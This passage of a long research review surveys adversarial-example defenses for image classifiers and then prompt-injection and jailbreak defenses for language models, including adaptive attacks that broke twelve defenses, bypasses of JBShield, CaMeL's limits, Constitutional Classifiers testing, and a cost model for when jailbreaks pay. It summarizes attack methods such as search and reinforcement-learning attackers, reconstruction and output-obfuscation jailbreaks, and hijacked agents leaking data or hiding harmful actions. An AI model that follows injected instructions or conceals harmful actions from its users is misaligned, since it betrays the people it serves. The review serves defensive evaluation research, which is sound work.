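The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the original picture. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud with it. Among all classifiers that give label A to 90% of the original cloud, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share for A falls to $\Phi(1.28-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r=0.64$, where B's share also reaches one half. Any other classifier with the same two probabilities keeps A ahead of B up to at least that distance. Since a classifier with these probabilities could be the fragile one, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

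The PixelDP guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues replaced it by proving a stronger one, not by attacking it. They trained an ImageNet classifier with a provable accuracy of 49% against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

Such a guarantee covers only small changes to a picture. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a Euclidean length of 1.74, well beyond the radius of 0.64. For a color picture 224 pixels square, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly comes to 0.0017 per value, less than half the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. More noise increases the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ by classifying many noisy copies, perhaps 1,000 per picture, so each answer takes a lot of computation and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

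### Better tests

The breaks led more directly to better ways of testing. Athalye and colleagues listed signs of gradient masking that an evaluation can check for. A many-step attack should never do worse than a one-step attack, and an attacker who can see inside the network should never do worse than one who can't. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. An attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed. If a result fails one of these checks, the attack is probably at fault. Madry and colleagues had included all of these checks in their evaluation.

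In 2019, several of the attackers and defenders wrote guidelines together. The group included Carlini, who had broken defensive distillation, and Papernot, who had designed it. Carlini and colleagues told designers to try as hard as possible to defeat their own defense once they finish it. They also rejected tests against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that a defense exists. The 2017 study of ten detectors had included such an attacker to show how weak some detectors were, and later papers cited it to justify testing against nothing stronger. In the guidelines, the researchers behind the 2017 study said they regretted this and asked people to stop.

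Guidelines depend on people following them, so Croce and Hein (2020) automated part of the testing. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one alters random squares of the picture without using gradients. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

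One component addresses the flaw that had protected defensive distillation. The attack measures its progress with

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. (AutoAttack itself uses a variant that aims at particular wrong labels.) For logits of 5, 1 and 0, with the first label correct, the value is −0.8. For logits of 500, 100 and 0 it is also −0.8, so a network can no longer hide its gradient by inflating its logits.

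In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built a leaderboard around AutoAttack and restricted which models could enter. A model must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the three sources of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had identified. Defenses with a proof of robustness, such as randomized smoothing, are exempt.

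AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, and a new defense can resist it without being robust, as Ensemble Everything Everywhere did. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. For example, inserting the MeanSparse operation into the leading CIFAR-10 network after training raised its score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack with a substitute gradient, the technique from 2018, then reduced the score to 73.10%, which is lower than the network scored without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with the two other networks for which RobustBench lists both versions.

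### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

The table lists the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for each publication year, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each entry's robust accuracy is the lowest anyone has demonstrated for it. The newest entries date from 2024.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
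| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported slightly better results, with accuracy of 95.76% on unaltered pictures and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The network still gets about one in four attacked pictures wrong. On CIFAR-100, the reported robust accuracy was only 44.07%.

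Much of the recent progress came from more training pictures. Wu and colleagues trained a network on only the original CIFAR-10 pictures and got 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training pictures came from an image generator, they got 73.77%. Larger networks help too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous record, though with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. It also beat earlier networks of its kind against attacks that used other distance measures, which it had not been trained to resist.

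But scale alone won't close the gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over $10^{21}$ for their own best network. They also showed people some of the attacked pictures and estimated that human accuracy would be near 90% too. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network could get a perfect score only by giving some labels that people would consider wrong.

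Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The 98 robust networks in the main CIFAR-10 test averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. The comparison with similar designs is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, although about half of its matches across all the tests are approximate. Bunzel still names the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, a figure that the leaderboard has since corrected.

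### Side benefits

Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that people can interpret. When an attacker alters an image to make such a network label it "cat", the changes tend to look like parts of a cat, whereas the panda's pattern looked like static. Researchers can therefore use these networks to study what a classifier responds to. There may also be a link with human vision, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that small changes fool people more easily when the attacker computes them on a robust network.

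Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed that readable gradients don't prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues still thought its way of combining resolutions had many uses, including visualizing what models have learned and generating images with a model built only to match pictures with text, neither of which requires the defense to stop attacks.

### Which gains needed the broken defenses?

Many-step adversarial training probably owes little to the broken image defenses. Madry and colleagues published it in 2017, before Athalye and colleagues broke seven defenses from the same conference, so those breaks could not have guided its design. It grew out of the failure of one-step training, an earlier version of the same idea. Researchers found out why one-step training was weak and built a strong defense from the part that worked.

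Randomized smoothing would probably have been developed even without the breaks. Its mathematics came from privacy research, and two other defenses with proofs had already been accepted at that 2018 conference, so the search for guarantees was well under way. The breaks may have sped up that search by making experimental evidence look unreliable, but it's hard to say by how much.

The testing tools are the best evidence that the broken defenses were useful. RobustBench's entry rules and AutoAttack's protection against inflated logits address specific failures of published defenses. But attackers already had some of the techniques for testing defenses. Athalye and colleagues traced the simplest form of their substitute gradient to a 2013 method for training networks, and they had been averaging gradients over random transformations since 2017. The tools also made real progress visible. If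 false claims of 57% are common, nobody can tell whether a new training method that gains two points is an improvement.

Researchers learned much less from later breaks. Breaking the seven defenses in 2018 produced three general attack techniques, but in 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote that breaking a defense had become "mainly an exercise in rigorously applying known techniques". Another defense that fails through gradient masking is evidence that designers still make the mistake, but it adds almost nothing to our understanding of why such defenses fail.

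That makes it hard to dismiss the other work researchers could have done instead. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it is still unclear which approaches work. If each paper took one person six months, which is only a guess, they took 1,500 years of skilled labor. Carlini and colleagues argue that the artificial problem is worth studying because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that thousands of papers were needed.

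Recent evidence supports both sides. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events and asked commercial AI models whether the events were real. The share of answers calling the events fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini model. The attackers had no access to the models' weights and used techniques about a decade old. Adversarial examples therefore do matter outside the laboratory, as the field's supporters said they would, and a decade of research on defenses did not keep these products safe.

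The same paper concludes that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for systems of this kind. Adversarial training reduces accuracy and provides no guarantee. Randomized smoothing's guarantee is usually too small and requires too much computation. The paper recommends protecting the whole system, for example by having cameras cryptographically sign their pictures, instead of waiting for a robust network.

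Effort spent on defenses could have gone into that kind of work, or into something with no obvious connection to security. Diffusion models, for example, helped raise CIFAR-10 robust accuracy above 70%, but researchers had developed them to make better pictures.

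## Have defenses for language models repeated the record?

According to Nasr and colleagues, most researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models did not apply the lessons of the earlier breaks. They usually tested their defenses against a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. In October 2025 they reported getting past twelve recent defenses, with attack success rates above 90% for most. They published the work at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, in 2026.

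### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to help the model recognize its source. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. RPO automatically searches for a fixed instruction that blocks a set of known jailbreaks.

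StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model itself on sample attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions hidden in data. Circuit Breakers trains it to disrupt its own internal processing when that processing starts to lead to a harmful answer.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for signs of an attack. All but Model Armor, which is proprietary, are small classifiers trained on a mix of ordinary prompts and known attacks.

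Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the material the agent read, not the user.

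Nasr and colleagues used the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense. Gradient attacks, which had beaten so many image defenses, are much weaker against language models. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't make a tiny change like adding 0.007 to a pixel value. The attacker can only use the gradient to guess which replacement tokens might help, and then has to try them. A standard version makes 512 trials at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune 20 tokens. The team used a gradient attack only on RPO.

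The reinforcement-learning attack uses a second language model as the attacker. This model writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and there are 32 sessions per target. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights so that it produces more texts like the successful ones.

In the search attack, one language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The best attempts go into the next round, and the search continues for up to 800 queries.

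The remaining attackers were more than 500 people who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agents' actions, but the organizers didn't tell them that some agents had defenses.

### What got through

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. It also made a model protected by Data Sentinel do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate.

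Nasr and colleagues ran the same search against the other seven defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email, travel bookings and workplace chat while reading material that may contain hidden instructions. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, plus one column for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defense | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | Search success on GPT-5 Mini |
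|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Comparison with the top row distinguishes a worthless defense from a partial one. With Gemini, the search needed a median of 14 queries against Spotlighting and 13 with no defense, so Spotlighting barely slowed the attacker. PIGuard helped more, cutting the attack success rate to 71% and more than tripling the median number of queries among successful searches. But the agent then completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%, which few companies would accept.

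The table also shows that the static attack was a poor measure of the defenses. The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting came from a test that combined it with MetaSecAlign. With Gemini, Spotlighting reduced static attack success only from 30% to 28%. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even without a defense, so a defense that did nothing would have appeared to give perfect protection.

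Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses make a system no more robust. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that conclusion, because Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger search budget would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini, but didn't test this. In the human contest, attempts against Spotlighting succeeded more often than attempts against the undefended system on four of six models, so its protection was at best unreliable.

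People still found attacks that the search missed. In each of the 29 scenarios that both had tried, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans because it matches as many as several hundred people against a single run of the search. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, a designer who runs only an automated attack can't assume that it has found the worst case.

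### Old mistakes in new systems

Most of these failures resemble earlier failures of image defenses. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks failed for language models, much as weak forms of adversarial training had failed for image classifiers. Their search also fooled the model and its detector at the same time, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks had in 2017.

Data Sentinel and MELON violate Kerckhoffs's principle because they depend on attackers not learning how they work. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense. When the attacking model received a full description of MELON, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

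Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already bypassed all eight defenses they examined in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates consistently above 50%. None of these researchers worked on the image studies or with Nasr, so the record is less likely to depend on one unusually skilled group of attackers.

The two studies broke all twenty defenses they tested, but that is not a failure rate for the whole field. Some defenses may be in both studies and so counted twice. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve to cover a range of techniques. They left out a family of defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks they used were bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

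### JBShield and its successor

A break can also lead directly to a new defense, as it did in Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*. JBShield looks for jailbreaks inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, and JBShield measures how closely these point in a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, which it computes from sample prompts. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high enough:

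$$s_{\text{toxic}} \ge T_{\text{toxic}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}} \ge T_{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

An attacker therefore needs to lower only one of the two scores. JBShield's designers reported 0% success for their own adaptive attack, but Derya and Sunar found no detailed description of that attack and no code for it.

They attacked JBShield on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by adding a computer-generated string to each forbidden request. Strings that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. Strings that also lowered the toxic score succeeded up to 53.4% of the time, or 30.7% when JBShield's second component, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, was also running.

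These percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no string. The more elaborate attack's 53.4% is 47 successes among 88 strings, from 100 requests. A simpler attack that only lowered the toxic score has a reported rate of 50.0%, which is 47 successes among 94 strings. Both attacks therefore succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. The two-part rule was weak enough for an attacker to exploit directly.

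Derya and Sunar then noticed that the successful prompts looked odd in layers that JBShield doesn't check. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes 15 measurements, from three layers at each of the last five tokens. It computes the distance $d_+$ from the typical measurements for harmless prompts and the distance $d_-$ from those for openly harmful prompts, and flags a prompt that is far from both:

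$$\min(d_+,\, d_-) > T.$$

They set $T$ so that RTV would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. Most openly harmful prompts pass RTV, since the model can refuse them by itself.

RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to beat JBShield, but those prompts were not designed to evade RTV. They therefore also designed attacks against RTV, using full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 514.5 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

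That is a large improvement, and the break directly led to it. But JBShield's 0% also came from its designers' own adaptive attack, and most of the thirteen image defenses that failed in 2020 had passed such a test. Designers tend to attack a new defense in ways they already had in mind. For example, Derya and Sunar tried to make jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts, although RTV also lets through prompts that resemble openly harmful ones. They tested one model and one type of adaptive attack, with a limit of 600 steps, so the 7% is a lower bound on what a strong attacker could achieve.

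Some existing attacks already evade detection more often. RTV missed 42% of the natural-sounding prompts from PAIR, an older automated method, compared with 23% for JBShield. It also did worse than JBShield on two of the eight other standard attacks. Derya and Sunar acknowledge most of these limits and add that they have not tried attacks on the model's numerical inputs, a type of attack that has beaten related detectors.

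### Are the problems harder than before?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made every stage of this research harder. They gave the paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Success is easy to define for an attack on an image classifier but harder to define for a jailbreak, because "harmful" has no formal definition and nothing limits what the attacker may write. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage word for word gets harmful output, but this reveals nothing about the model's weaknesses.

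Defenses with guarantees are much harder to build without a limit on the attacker. Randomized smoothing works because researchers can calculate how far a small change to a picture could shift the classifier's answer. There is no comparable calculation for the difference between a forbidden request and the same request inside a story. Attackers may have even more freedom with models meant to resist retraining, because they can change the weights as well as the input.

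Defenses for language models are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a designer could build the same judge into the defense and block every answer it flags. The defense would then get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers often can't repeat an experiment on the same system.

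One counterargument is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures correctly. A classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never say. Another objection is that the field only looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to small, well-defined problems.

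The argument about definitions is convincing for jailbreaks but weaker for prompt injection, where anyone can check whether the agent sent the email. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues only partly support the argument that testing is too hard. Their automated search missed attacks that people found, so automated tests are less dependable for language models than for image classifiers. But against Gemini, the search typically succeeded within 50 queries, so most designers could have found the problem by running a few dozen adaptive queries.

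### Deployed models

The new title is also stronger than some recent evidence supports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined, and safeguards varied in strength between models.

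*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message. Every model failed sometimes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries against Opus 4.5 and 8 against Gemini. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of ideas.

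A single attempt in real use is probably less dangerous than these rates suggest, because contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Experts may succeed more often, though, since the contest was open to anyone. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so developers can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

Static tests remain misleading even for newer models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the attacker's first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt. Attacks succeeded least often overall against Claude Opus 4.6, but in one scenario it failed 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

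A harmless final answer can also hide a successful attack. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak defenses on agents built from two small models and found that a filter could make the reply harmless after the agent's plans, memory or tool use had become unsafe.

Whether this is progress depends on the measure. Experts can still break every system tested, which supports the view of Rando and colleagues that only the average case has improved much. But the 40-fold rise in expert effort means that even the strongest attackers must work harder, which matters if some of them give up. It is harder to say which published defenses deserve credit, because companies combine training with safety classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and disclose only some of the details.

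### Restricting what an agent can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't try to recognize attacks. Five of its designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, also helped attack the twelve defenses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how CaMeL performs with recent models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program to read the notes, summarize them, and send the result to Julie. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before each action.

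If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the second model may follow it and write something odd in the summary. But the second model can't send email, and the first model never receives the instruction. The program's only sending step is addressed to Julie. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction, so it is closer to the guarantee of randomized smoothing than to a low attack success rate.

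According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran harder tests with several cooperating agents. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixes the plan in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its program already contains.

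The same tests showed that CaMeL can fail when agents pass text to each other. One agent may include an attacker's text from a database in a request to a second agent, which then treats that text as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this route to make a group of agents leak data even though each agent was running CaMeL. On AgentDojo tasks adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell to zero when they made agents send instructions and data through separate channels. The attacks were static, so these numbers are weaker evidence than the design itself. CaMeL's security claim covers only a single agent, so the leak isn't strictly a break, but many companies now build systems out of several agents.

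Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to defend. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for them by having the first model write long programs with many fallback branches. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add new steps, but could choose among the existing ones. For example, if the program includes a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice in an advertisement can lead the agent to click on it and open a malicious site. Security rules help little because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

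The software that enforces the separation can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's tracking sometimes labels data as trusted when it depends on something untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL's plans are written in, and recommends a language designed for security. Programmers know how to find and fix such errors, but no known training method makes a model always ignore malicious text.

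CaMeL protects users by treating their requests as trusted and all other input as untrusted. It does nothing against jailbreaks, because there the user is the attacker. Developers who want to stop a user from obtaining dangerous information still have to rely on training and filters.

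## Does a filter that can be beaten still raise attackers' costs?

The best-measured filters against jailbreaks are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company built to keep its chatbots from revealing how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, techniques that each work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an attacker without scientific training needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A trick that works on one question in ten is of little use to such an attacker.

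### How the classifiers learn

Training the classifiers starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not mustard gas, according to Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks. The classifiers train on all of this, along with ordinary requests that teach them not to flag too much. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

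One classifier reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the chatbot writes it, so users can start reading at once. After each token, this second classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that estimate passes a threshold.

### Testing the first version

Anthropic designed and graded all the tests of the first version described here, though outsiders did much of the attacking. To test a prototype first, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs cash-reward programs for finding security flaws. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active and estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports submitted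 got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. The best of these mostly exploited the grading, for example by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

One report seemed at first to show a universal attack, but the cause was a programming error in the software around the classifier, which let the chatbot write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

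The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. No company could sell such a product, so the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak are not evidence about a filter that anyone would use.

Anthropic then built a lighter version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the attempts used techniques that were not in the training data, which makes the test harder than many. But the set of attempts was fixed, so the test did not measure how the filter holds up against attackers who adapt to it.

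An adaptive test followed in February 2025, when Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours.

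This wasn't strictly a break, because the classifiers were a partial defense and Anthropic had described them as one. It had written beforehand that some universal jailbreaks might get through but would take far more effort to find.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that keep triggering them and fix any weakness it found. But a real attacker would have more than a week and might hope for much more than a share of $55,000.

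Sharma and colleagues also tried a sample of requests from the prototype test on models with and without the filter. The requests succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, 14% against one with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the unprotected model produced few harmful answers, probably because participants had watered down their questions to get them past the filter.

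### What the second version took from the first

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the system after further testing exposed two weaknesses. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden request and has the chatbot put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the chatbot disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Some winners of the public challenge had used such disguises. Both attacks worked because one classifier read only the request and the other read only the answer.

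Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation. They offset the increase by first screening every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation, then sending only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

In the final design, the cheap first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal numbers at each token:

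$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^\top\psi_t+b\big)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the internal numbers at token $t$, training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability of harm. Since the chatbot has already computed $\psi_t$, the probe adds very little computation. By the paper's estimate, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

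The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker has to fool both at the same time. That is harder, but the 2017 attacks on image detectors showed that it is possible.

The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested with paid attackers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

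| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Computing cost of filter | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

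Four of the attacks on the first design worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. About 1,700 hours of attacks on the last system turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model.

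Testers found too few high-risk vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. At the rate for two classifiers in stages, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The probe certainly made the filter cheaper to run, but it may not have made it stronger. There is better evidence that the newer systems improved on the first design. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally strong, the first design would do this badly by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the prizes and half the questions before testing the last two systems.

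Paid volunteers are also not the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the announcement of the final design, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic researchers then tried it on the classifier protecting three of the company's models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past that classifier.

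### When does an attack pay?

All these filters can be beaten, so the remaining question is whether beating them costs more than it is worth to the attacker. A simple model helps. An attack pays when

$$V > \frac{F}{n} + m + pL.$$

$V$ is what one use of the jailbreak is worth, after allowing for any damage it does to the chatbot's answers. $F$ is the cost of finding the jailbreak, and $n$ is how many times people can use it before the developer patches it. Each use costs $m$ in time and fees. The attacker is caught with probability $p$ and then loses $L$, which might be an account or, in a serious case, their freedom.

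Suppose a swindler could earn $200 from each answer by an unprotected chatbot. A jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and reduces the value of each answer by a quarter, so $V$ is $150. Each use costs $5 and carries a 1% chance of losing $2,000, so $m + pL$ is $25. The attack pays only if $F/n$, the cost of finding the jailbreak divided by the number of uses, is below $125, which requires more than 40 uses.

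| Situation | Uses before a patch | Cost per use | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swindler keeps the jailbreak secret | 10 | $525 | No |
| The finder shares it on a forum | 1,000 | $30 | Yes |
| The finder shares it, but the developer patches it quickly | 20 | $275 | No |

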